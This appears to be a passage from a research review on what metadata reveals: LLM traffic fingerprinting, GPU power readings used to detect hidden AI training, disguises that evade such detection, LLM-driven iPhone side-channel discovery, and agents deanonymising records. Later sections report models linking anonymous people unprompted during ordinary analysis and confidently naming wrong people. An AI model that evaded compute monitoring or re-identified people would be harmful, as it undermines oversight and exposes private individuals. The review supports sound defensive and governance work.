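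The clinic's log records one total size for each response and no individual packets. In the same study, a classifier using only the total volume of the response identified the right model 23% of the time, compared with 87% using burst sizes and 10% by guessing. When identifying which of six types of request had been made, such as mathematics or summarising, it was right 37% of the time using volume alone and 67% using the full pattern of the response, compared with 17% by chance. A log of totals therefore reveals much less than a recording of the packets, but still allows better guesses than chance.

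Agents leave more varied traces than chatbots because they use tools. Generating an image, for instance, produces a short text, a wait and then a large burst of traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a small neural network to recognise 50 specialised agents from such patterns. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866 out of 1. They then tried to infer people's jobs from the agents they used. For simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of AI, the correct job category was among the top three guesses, out of twelve categories, in 73.9% of cases. Random guessing would give 25%. Across all occupations the figure was 58.9%. For 49 real people, using the agents they said they preferred, it was 69.1%.

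A website's operator can observe more about a visitor than someone intercepting the encrypted traffic can. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues built a site that logged connection settings, request headers, mouse movements and keystrokes, then sent six web agents, human visitors and conventional crawlers to it. The agents built on Claude and Gemini looked almost identical at the network level but moved the mouse and typed differently. A single decision tree distinguished all the visitors without error. However, the test used only one site, with pages designed to bring out such differences, and the F1 score was just above 0.6 after only three requests.

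Identification is harder when the system could be any kind of program. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for unauthorised agents on office computers and compared each one with a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. Two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent. A detector had to know which service the program was contacting to tell agents from their twins.

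### Messages between cooperating agents

Agents also pass work to one another, often across company boundaries, using shared protocols such as A2A. An observer who sees one agent contact a sanctions-screening service, then a payment service, then a contract reviewer can guess that someone is preparing a cross-border deal. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) tested how much an observer can infer when the services' names don't reveal what they do. He connected official sample agents, running on real OpenAI and Gemini models, into 270 workflows of nine types. The observer saw only which addresses exchanged messages and each message's time, direction and size.

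From this metadata alone, a classifier identified the type of task with an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.11 by chance. Its accuracy was 0.37 after the first 30% of a workflow and reached the full 0.67 after 40%. An early guess is useful because the observer can act before the agents finish. In a closed test, an observer used the opening of each workflow to predict which item it would bid for, then tried to buy that item first. The observer won almost every high-value round, while a competitor choosing blindly won 17%.

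The classifier had learned to recognise particular workflows rather than the tasks themselves. Each type of task had three versions, made from different combinations of agents. When Dangol withheld one version from training and tested on it, accuracy fell to 0.18. Pouryousef and colleagues found a similar but smaller drop. Their classifier identified the tasks of agent teams with 83% accuracy when it had trained on teams organised in the same way, but 52% when it had trained on teams with a different structure. An observer can therefore learn most from a company that runs the same procedures every day.

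The same method identified the type of request more accurately from production records of microservices, the small programs that together make up a large web service. Its accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.66 for agents on matching features, so agents are not unusually revealing. The clinic would hold records similar to the microservice ones if it switched tracing on.

Giving the agents fresh addresses for each workflow gave almost no protection on its own, and making messages uniform in size and timing still left accuracy in identifying workflows at about four times chance. Combining the two measures reduced it to chance in this dataset. On a live connection, the number of messages still distinguished the workflows, and hiding that number required a constant stream of dummy traffic amounting to 16 times the original volume.

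### When a large model reads the traffic

Most of these attacks use decision trees or small neural networks trained for the purpose. The LSTM that sorted medical conversations took about ten minutes to train on a single gaming graphics card. These results show that metadata can be harmful, but not that an observer needs a capable AI model. Two studies used a large language model to analyze the traffic itself.

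*NetEcho* describes an attack that aims to recover whole conversations. The attacker first uses the target service as an ordinary customer and stores thousands of conversations together with their packet patterns. When the attacker observes a victim's traffic, a small classifier picks the likely topic and a search finds the stored conversations with the most similar patterns. A language model then writes an answer that resembles those examples and fits the victim's token counts and lengths. A second model guesses the question that led to this answer. The attacker can send that guess to the service, compare the resulting pattern with the victim's, and repeat.

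Zhang, Wu and colleagues used this method to recover, on average, about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. That is far more than a topic label, and a decision tree probably could not produce it. Still, the small classifier and the search do much of the work of inferring content from the traffic, while the language models supply plausible text. The medical questions also came from structured records and asked which disease on a given list matched the symptoms, so much of the wording must have been predictable. A patient's unstructured account would be harder to reconstruct.

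*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could infer a user's question from a different kind of metadata, the names of the websites a research agent visited. Research agents that run on a user's own computer visit 70 to 140 websites for one question, and an internet provider can usually see the site names even though the pages are encrypted. Jeong and colleagues showed a model five lists of sites with the questions behind them, then asked it to work out the question behind a new list. GPT-4 scored each guess from 0 to 1 on whether it had the same purpose as the real question and called for the same kind of source.

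| Model reading the list | Same purpose | Same kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.765 | 0.785 |
| GPT-4o | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.770 | 0.720 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 0.675 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.665 | 0.630 |

Gemma 3 is small enough to run on a laptop, yet it scored within about 0.1 of the best models. Giving GPT-4o five examples helped about as much as replacing Gemma with a far larger model. With only 20 test questions, small differences mean little, and all of these models are more than a year old. But a language model contributes background knowledge of what the websites are about, so even the weakest one needed no training for the task. When Jeong and colleagues added the timing of the visits, GPT-4o's guesses did not consistently improve.

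They also tried to infer personal traits from a week of an agent's browsing on behalf of 35 invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth on up to 19 of a person's 32 traits, and seven sessions revealed more than three did. Some high scores may have little to do with the traffic. Veteran status scored 0.90, but few people are veterans, so a model that always answered "no" might have done about as well.

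## What do usage and power metrics reveal about what a machine is doing?

A reading of processor load or power use is even less directly related to content than the size of an encrypted packet, because it combines everything a machine is doing into one number. The clinic takes a reading only once an hour, but other systems take one every second or faster, and a series of readings can reveal what kind of work a machine is doing. Much of the recent evidence concerns GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Some proposals for regulating AI would require inspectors to know when a data centre is training a large model, so researchers have tested whether power and usage readings can reveal this.

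### Why training has a rhythm and model serving does not

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, calculates how to change its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce its errors, and updates them. Large models train on thousands of GPUs at once. Each GPU processes its own share of the examples, which takes a lot of power, and then the GPUs exchange their results before the next step begins. They have little to calculate during this exchange, so their power use drops.

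The GPUs' power use rises and falls together because every training step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so their individual swings add up instead of averaging out. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data centre with 83,000 GPUs. They report that letting each chip manage its own power doesn't work for such training, since a few slow chips hold up the entire job. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Power engineers study this pattern because it can set off oscillations in the electricity grid. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model it as a high-power compute phase alternating with a low-power communication phase, both varying randomly in length and power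 level.

Serving a model doesn't produce the regular power swings that training does. Requests arrive at irregular times and need answers of different lengths, so serving software adds requests to its current batch and removes them at every step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that this spreads the fluctuations over a broad range of frequencies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out that serving may also use smaller groups of synchronised machines, which makes the swings smaller.

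### Detecting training from the chip, the cable and the building

Three studies from 2026 tried to detect training from measurements taken at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard counters that Nvidia GPUs report to software: processor load, memory load, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. All three studies also tested detection against operators who try to disguise their training.

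| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | Nine counters in the GPU | Current in one GPU's power cable | Simulated power of a data centre |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20 |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 recordings of five seconds | 200 five-minute traces with training and 200 without |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
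| Detection of the hardest disguises | 43–87% | 48–88% | 27% of five-minute windows |

Always answering "training" would have been right for 62% of Rahman and Tajdari's runs and 55% of Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, so both classifiers learned a good deal from the readings. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the half-minute windows without training, so if one window in 100 contained training, about a quarter of its alarms would be right.

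The counters work well across different hardware if the classifier is trained on enough GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of nine models and tested it on the remaining one, it classified undisguised work with more than 99% accuracy every time. When they trained it on a single consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%. They expect power to remain a useful clue because training on a text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it, since calculating how the weights should change takes about twice as much as the processing itself.

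Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier cannot have relied on the communication phase, because a lone GPU has no others to communicate with. The clearest clue in their recordings was the weight update. They expect memory speed to limit this operation, which would explain why the processor draws less power and the current has a distinctive pattern. The classifier does not need such a fast probe, since its accuracy was still 94.6% with 1/256 of the readings. The recordings of serving are incomplete, because they cover models reading prompts but not writing answers token by token, which is a large part of what a chatbot does.

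In a whole data centre, the rhythm itself is the clue, but it drifts as chips heat up or network links become congested. A test that looks for a fixed frequency soon loses it. In the simulation, the better of two such tests detected 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following a wandering tone, which engineers developed for sonar and physicists later used to search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute trace into N = 36 overlapping frames and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency k for each frame j, that has the highest score:

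V = (1/N) × [Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

L(k, j) is the logarithm of how far frequency k stands out from the typical frequency in frame j. The penalty λ lowers a path's score for large jumps between frames. A training run leaves a strong frequency that moves slowly, so a path can follow it and score high throughout. Serving also produces strong frequencies, but they change from one frame to the next, so a path loses points by following them. This tracker detected every run when the rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% when it wandered by 1.5.

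The tracker needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, its detection rate fell to 33%. One reading per second was enough for Rahman and Tajdari because they had nine counters, including memory use and data transfers, rather than power alone. The clinic's hourly figure would miss such a rhythm completely, and none of these studies suggests that an hourly average reveals much beyond how busy a machine was.

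Disguises worked best against classifiers that had not been trained on them. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures come from operators who had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99% of the time, and an additional rule raised its score on the fourth to at least 98%. Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69% in their tests, and the most effective disguise in the simulation required 93% more computation to train a small model equally well. That disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, but a test that combined weak signals across windows caught 87% of such runs within a day, with false alarms for about one benign run in 1,000. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped this test however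 long it ran.

### A schedule is not proof of training

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power traces behind the data-centre figures because measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. Ko and Zhu took the settings for the training half from published measurements, which gives that half some support. In their model, computing fills 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during communication. *EasyRider* describes a much larger drop, so the rhythm could be easier to detect in some real clusters than in the simulation.

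The serving half is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves. They based it on how serving software schedules its work, but have not checked it against real traces. They made the fluctuations large so that detection would not be easy. The 1% false alarm rate still depends on this design, because they set the alarm threshold using simulated serving. If serving in a real data centre were more regular, the same threshold would produce more false alarms. An inspector would have to recalibrate the threshold using power data from the same facility during a period known to be free of training.

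Even with perfect data, the meter could mistake other work for training, because any job that alternates between hard work and waiting about once a second could set it off. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of running a model over a large batch of test questions, which repeats synchronised calculations and transfers much as training does. A program that sends requests at fixed intervals could have the same effect. The researchers also found a slow oscillation in a single Nvidia A100 that came from the card's own power controller. An alarm would therefore justify an inspection but could not establish what the machines were computing. The detector also cannot measure how large a job is, which is a problem if a facility has permission to run small training jobs.

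### Are GPU counters privacy-preserving?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their counters as "privacy-preserving" because software can read them without access to a model's weights, training data or hyperparameters (the settings that determine how large a model is and how it learns). This would make monitoring acceptable to companies that want to keep their models secret.

However, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, had already inferred hyperparameters from two of the same counters, power and temperature. They studied transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads, which relate the words to one another. Models with more layers and heads need more computation, so they draw more power and heat the chip faster.

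Chaudhuri and colleagues ran eight public language models on an Nvidia A40 and made 100 two-minute recordings of each, reading both counters about seven times a second. They trained a small neural network on 80% of the recordings. It identified which of four model families was running with an average accuracy of 89%, even when another program was using the GPU. Within two of the families, it then identified the number of layers or attention heads without error. This required no special access rights. Cloud providers can divide one GPU among several customers, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, so one customer can see the effect of another's work.

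The network got its perfect scores by choosing among very few models. In the Meta family, it only had to tell a 12-layer model from a 24-layer one, and the most varied family had four models. All eight models are small by current standards, and the network was not meant to recognise a design it had never seen. *Energon* therefore shows that someone can use power data to pick a model from a known list, but not that they could work out the design of a secret model. Even so, picking from a list can be useful to an attacker. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the same method on image-recognition models, built substitutes with the designs it identified, and altered images until they fooled the substitutes. On average, these images also fooled the original models more than 93% of the time.

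In response to the finding, Nvidia said that customers should disable telemetry for more sensitive uses, including GPUs divided among customers, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose.

*Energon* concerned the secrets of a model's owner, whereas Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, used GPU power to infer a user's age. Their model condenses part of the conversation so far into a fixed-size block of numbers. It contains many small networks, called experts, and activates only a few of them for each token. The stored conversation influences which experts the model activates, which changes how long the GPU stays busy. From the power of the whole GPU, someone using an account without special rights could estimate when each calculation ended and, from the differences in duration, the age of the person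 who had written the stored text. The requests they sent while measuring contained nothing private.

This attack requires far more than a copy of some logs. The researchers ran it on their own service, which let the attacker send repeated requests to the victim's session, alongside reference sessions for comparison. The attacker also had to calibrate the method beforehand on other people's sessions. All the people were invented, and the final test included 60 of them. The experiment shows that personal information can affect power readings, but it provides little evidence of how often an attacker could extract that information from a commercial service.

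"Privacy-preserving" is therefore accurate about what the monitoring software reads but misleading about what someone could infer from the readings. Using the term repeats the clinic's mistake of judging data only by whether it contains content. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues took readings seven times as often as Rahman and Tajdari, and Fu and colleagues about 40 to 50 times as often. None of the three studies tried to extract a model's design or a user's age from one reading per second. But Rahman and Tajdari's monitor records seven counters that *Energon* did not use. One is the amount of memory in use, which gives a rough upper limit on a model's size because the weights usually have to fit in that memory.

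### How SCAgent searches an iPhone for leaks

In the GPU studies, people chose which readings to examine. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave that task to a language model in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*. Their system, SCAgent, looks for ways one iPhone app could learn what the user is doing in another.

Apple had already restricted what apps on its iOS system can read about the phone. Android and related systems have procfs, which reports how much processor time, memory and network traffic each program uses, and attackers have exploited it in many ways. iOS has no procfs and gives apps only totals for the whole phone. When researchers showed that even these totals could reveal what users were doing, Apple made some of them less precise and updated them less often. Two earlier teams had found 11 such leaks in iOS, the first team by manual inspection in 2018 and the second with the help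 of keyword searches in 2023.

SCAgent first looks for activities that users would want to keep private. An AI agent navigates popular apps, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judges whether each action could reveal a person's intentions, characteristics or private circumstances. The agent examined 1,433 actions. In Flo, a period-tracking app, the sensitive ones included switching on pregnancy tracking and recording unprotected sex. The agent uses the Android versions of the apps because suitable agents for iPhones are scarce, but all measurements are made on iPhones.

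Next, the language model reads technical documentation and proposes batches of ten system readings that might reveal these activities. A verifier, also based on Gemini 3 Pro, rejects proposals that contradict the documentation or that an ordinary app could not carry out in the background. In a quick test on a phone, each remaining reading must identify the activity at least twice as often as random guessing would. SCAgent uses the reasons for each rejection to improve the next batch and stops when the verifier accepts fewer than a fifth of a batch.

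The verifier matters because 41 of the 80 proposals failed its checks. Ten of those assumed abilities that iOS denies to background apps or to apps in general, one was a duplicate, and 30 were possible but did not distinguish the activities well enough. The 39 accepted measurements use 24 different system interfaces, and no earlier study of iOS had reported any of them.

One of the new measurements Xu and colleagues describe is the amount of free disk space. Apps and web pages constantly save and delete temporary files, each in its own pattern, and this reading alone was enough to identify the app on screen 93.1% of the time. Most of the other measurements require the spying app to do something, such as giving the graphics chip a tiny task and timing it, which shows how busy other apps are keeping the chip.

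Finally, SCAgent measures how much the readings reveal. The researchers recorded each activity 50 times, using 40 recordings as examples and 10 as tests. SCAgent uses TabPFN, a model already trained on a huge number of artificial tables, because it can classify new data from a few examples. Training a separate neural network for every activity would take much more data.

### A small gain in accuracy and a larger one in discovery

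Xu and colleagues tested whether an app running in the background could identify which of 100 popular apps, or which of 100 popular websites, the user had opened. A random guess would be right 1% of the time in either case.

| Method | 100 apps | 100 websites |
|---|---|---|
| Manual search (2018) | 89.2% | 68.5% |
| Keyword search (2023) | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| SCAgent | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| SCAgent without any previously known leak | 95.0% | 90.1% |
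| SCAgent on iOS 26.4.2 | 82.0% | 96.5% |

Most of these tests used an iPhone 14 with iOS 16.3, an old version that let the researchers automate the recordings. The check on iOS 26.4.2 tests whether Apple has closed the leaks since then. Accuracy for websites barely fell, and the 1,200 test recordings make that result solid. For apps, the researchers had to collect the data by hand, with only four examples and one test recording per app. With 100 tests in total, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 73% and 88%, and the drop from 98.1% may be due to the lack of examples rather than to any improvement in iOS.

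SCAgent was about as accurate at identifying activities within apps. It identified which of six activities was taking place in Flo 97.1% of the time, or 94.3% without the previously known leaks, compared with 17% for guessing. But every test recording came from one of the activities being tested, and a real spying app would also have to handle everything else people do on their phones.

SCAgent is only three to four percentage points more accurate than the 2023 method, and the language model accounts for only part of that gain. When Xu and colleagues gave TabPFN only the leaks from the earlier studies, it still identified apps with nearly 98% accuracy. The newly found measurements therefore added less than half a point for apps, though they added three to five points for websites. Replacing TabPFN with the type of neural network used in 2023 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for apps and 0.5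 for websites. TabPFN is not a language model, so most of the improvement in identifying apps came from a better statistical method.

The gain in discovery is much larger. Two teams of specialists had reported 11 leaks between them, and a single automated search added 39. Based on the researchers' figures, all 80 proposals cost less than $2 in model fees and took about an hour to generate and check. An older model, GPT-4o, found 34 leaks in the same way, so the search does not depend on the newest models. These results are better evidence than the power experiments that a model can suggest where to look, as well as make known analyses easier.

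Some of the 39 may be of little use on their own, because a reading that is right 2% of the time in a test with 100 apps would pass the verifier's threshold. Several also exploit the same well-known effect, that a busy chip responds more slowly, and are new only in that nobody had reported an iPhone app measuring it that way. People still installed the apps, matched each Android activity to its iPhone equivalent and chose 18 sensitive activities for the final tests. Still, app identification was 95.0% accurate without any previously known leak, so blocking all 11 leaks from the earlier studies would have reduced accuracy by only about three points.

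Apple's App Store review did not stop the attack either. It approved Xu and colleagues' monitoring program, which they had disguised as an audio player. They never released the program, and they reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026. Apple was still examining the leaks when the researchers wrote their paper.

They also tested the two kinds of restriction that Apple had used before, slower updates and less exact values. Updating the readings a twentieth as often left accuracy above 98% for apps and above 90% for websites. Adding random noise worked better, cutting accuracy for websites to nearly 30% at the highest level they describe. That is still about 30 times what guessing would achieve, and the noise also made the readings less reliable for apps with a legitimate use for them.

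## Can a model put a name to records with the names removed?

User number 48213 in the clinic's log protects the patient only as long as no outsider can link it to a name. Several 2026 studies tested whether AI models can make such links, and some compared the models with older methods.

### From a location trace to a name

In their Swiss location study, Thees and colleagues automated the steps a private investigator might take. Each of the 43 simulated traces covered three weeks and included invented leisure stops, which made it harder to find the volunteer's real home and workplace. A group of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through each trace in three phases.

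First, the agents found the home and the workplace. They divided the map into cells of about 111 by 76 metres, picked the busiest ones, and searched those again with cells a tenth as wide. A place where the phone spent nights and weekends was probably the home. Next, they converted the home's coordinates into an address and looked up the building in a federal register. They could fully identify someone who lived in a single-family house, but a large block of flats could end the search. They also listed possible employers near the workplace. Finally, they searched public directories for people at the address, ranked these candidates by how well they fitted both places, and looked for confirmation on social media. If the evidence was too weak at any stage, the agents stopped without naming anyone.

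The method relies on home and work because very few people share both. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, calculated how many US workers share the same pair. At the level of census blocks, the median group is one person. It grows to 21 people for census tracts, which are larger, and to 34,980 for counties.

Thees and colleagues searched the web themselves and judged that public sources were sufficient to identify 25 of the 43 people. The agents correctly named 18 of these 25. For two of the other seven, they found the right household, and so at least the surname. For two more, they found the right name but considered the evidence insufficient. Of the 19 names they gave in total, the only wrong one was for one of the 16 people whom the researchers considered unidentifiable. The agents also placed another of the 16 in the wrong household.

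The agents were right 18 times out of 19, which is impressive, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. The rate also depends on how many people are identifiable. In this sample more than half were, and 33 of the 43 appeared by name on a company website. If only one person in ten were identifiable and the agents made errors at the same rates, they would name 72 people correctly and about 56 wrongly out of 1,000 traces. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single wrong name, but it shows why a buyer of commercial location data could not count on 95% accuracy.

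An older experiment, reported in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007), had much less success. Krumm took at least two weeks of GPS records from the cars of 172 drivers and estimated where each driver lived with simple rules, such as choosing the last stop before 3 a.m. He then searched a free online phone book for the name listed nearest to that point. The three best rules each named eight or nine drivers, about 5%, whereas the agents named 42% of the Swiss participants.

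The two samples are not equivalent, and the comparison exaggerates the progress. The phone book listed only 33% of Krumm's drivers at their own address, or about 57 people, so the nine correct names are about 16% of those who could have been identified. The corresponding Swiss figure is 72%. Krumm's drivers may also have parked some distance from home, while the simulated Swiss points clustered around the address. The tool that converted Krumm's coordinates into addresses was so poor that it assigned only 1.2% of the recorded points to the driver's home, and Krumm did not use workplaces to identify drivers.

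Some of the remaining gap must come from better maps and registers. Thees and colleagues did not test a simple program with access to today's address data, and they did not time a human investigator. Their results show that the task is now cheap, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI.

### Matching film ratings

Film ratings allow a fairer comparison, and they resemble a log because each record has a user number, an item, a value and a date. Netflix once released such records without names for a competition. In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published a method for matching them to a person's known ratings, giving more weight to rarely rated films.

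In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared this method with two AI agents. They drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data and took two to eight ratings from each as the reader's auxiliary data. To imitate imperfect knowledge, they changed about half of these ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agents received both sets of data and general instructions in plain language. They could write and run programs but could not search the web.

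| Ratings known | Classical, 14-day tolerance | Classical, 21-day tolerance | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With two known ratings, GPT-5 recovered 79.2% of identities, which Ko and colleagues compare with 56.0% for the classical method. The classical method's 60.2% is a fairer comparison, because the 56.0% result used a tolerance of 14 days, which is too narrow for dates that the researchers had shifted by up to 21. GPT-5 still did much better, but Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method, and its results varied widely between the three samples of users.

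GPT-5 apparently did better because it used weak clues, such as how close two dates were, to decide between similar candidates. A specialist could add those clues to the classical method, so the result does not prove that GPT-5 can find matches no person could. But GPT-5 did not need a specialist to tell it which clues to use. With four or more ratings, the classical method already identified over 90% of people, so GPT-5 had little room to improve on it. The same may be true for a log with many distinctive lines per user, provided the reader has matching records with names.

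The difference between old and new methods was much greater when Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Their language-model method found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for the classical method. But their version of the classical method used only 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities and programming languages, whereas the language models compared biographical summaries. Much of the gain may therefore come from being able to use text at all.

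Lermen and colleagues also tried to match 9,781 Reddit users across different film forums, using only what the users had written about films. When 99% of proposed matches had to be right, the language models found 2.8% of the true matches and the classical method found none. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. When 90% of matches had to be right, the models found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

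### Online profiles and interviews

Lermen and colleagues also asked an agent with access to the open web to name people from descriptions of their Hacker News activity. They chose 338 users who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so the right answers were known, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. These users were probably easier to identify than most, since people who publish a link to their real name have little reason to hide other details.

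In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used the interviews to test whether a model could identify people who had not published their identities alongside the text. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and a model with web search matched six of those to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have one author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the choice. The model was equally confident about a seventh match, but Li did not count it because the project was probably still under review.

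The success rate depends heavily on which interviews are included. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews that mentioned publications but 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and believed they had identified nine. The transcripts contradicted two further matches. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. None of these researchers had a list of the true names to check their matches against. Most of the interviewees remained anonymous, though some could become identifiable as their work is published.

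Even a few matches can be harmful. Li notes that some scientists criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the AI interviewer had promised participants from the general workforce that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

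The cost of trying is low in every study that reports it:

| Study | Records | Correct matches | Wrong or unconfirmed | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thees and colleagues | 43 location traces | 18 | 1 | $2.24 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 online profiles | 226 | 25 | $1 to $4 |
| Li | 24 interviews | 6 publications | 1 | Under $0.50 |

Text gives a reader far more clues to a person's identity than most telemetry does. In a few sentences, a scientist may mention an unusual method, the size of the team and the year a project ended, all of which a search engine can find. The clinic's log has no such details, and there is no public record of a patient's visits to its booking site to compare it with. An outsider with web search could therefore do little to identify a patient from the user number, times and response sizes alone.

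Some logs do contain text. Web addresses often include the words a person searched for, and error messages can repeat what a user typed. Ko and colleagues tested search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006. They removed histories in which people seemed to have searched for themselves and selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of the 40, an agent with web search proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers chose these histories because they looked promising, so this one-in-four rate is not an estimate for search logs in general.

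### What web search adds

Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They collected facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, using web pages these people had linked to. A language model used the facts to write fictional interviews in the style of Anthropic's, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. People asked to tell the fictional interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

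The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings, blocking search results from the original forum. The five best named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of these used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run without a provider that might refuse the request. More searching did not reliably improve results. The top five averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview.

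Without web search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15% to 28% of the people, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. The newer models had evidently learned about some of these people in training. In about half of its correct answers, Kimi K3 had searched for the right name before that name appeared in any result. When the researchers repeated those cases without search, 81% of the answers were still correct. A model can therefore hold auxiliary data from its training, and cutting off its internet access does not remove that data.

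For the other people, the main obstacle was finding a page about them. Once the right name appeared in the search results, the models chose it 91.2% of the time, but even the best configuration found the name for only 53.3% of people. Someone with no public trace would be much safer. Everyone in the test had introduced themselves to a large audience, and the interviews drew on web pages that the models could find. That probably explains much of the difference from the 3.4% in the real interviews.

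### Can the reader tell which names are wrong?

Wen and Li asked the models to rate their confidence in each name they suggested. For the six strongest configurations with search, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were right, but among names rated high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. So even when most of the names are wrong, a reader could automatically discard the doubtful ones and keep a fairly reliable list.

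How accurate these ratings are depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it reported very high confidence but only 44% when it reported high confidence. Without web search, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's most confident answers fell from 99% to 55%. A reader would not notice these differences without checking answers against known cases.

Filtering by confidence is also harder when few of the people sought have a match. Lermen and colleagues simulated this with Reddit users whose comments they had split into an earlier and a later account. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would find 9% of the matches, and 90% of its guesses would be correct. To achieve that, it would have to make false guesses for no more than about one in a million unmatched accounts. The researchers tested 5,000 unmatched accounts, too few to establish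 such a low rate. Even if they had seen no false guesses, the true rate could be six in 10,000, and then only about one guess in 70 would be correct.

For the person wrongly named, a confident mistake is worse than no answer. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose it. In 81.6% of these, the model named a specific other person instead of giving no name. With a location trace, such a mistake would link a stranger's movements to that person, including any visits to a hospital or a place of worship.

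### Linking people without being asked

A reader of anonymous records can identify someone without intending to. Ko and colleagues created pairs of small tables, one naming people and one anonymous, with exactly one person appearing in both. Each table had ten records, and the two shared five columns, two of which held unusually distinctive details. The researchers gave models the same tables with three requests. The first was an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second was to find anyone who appeared in both tables, and the third was to find a particular person. The figures show how often each model identified the right person, averaged over 60 pairs of tables.

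| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

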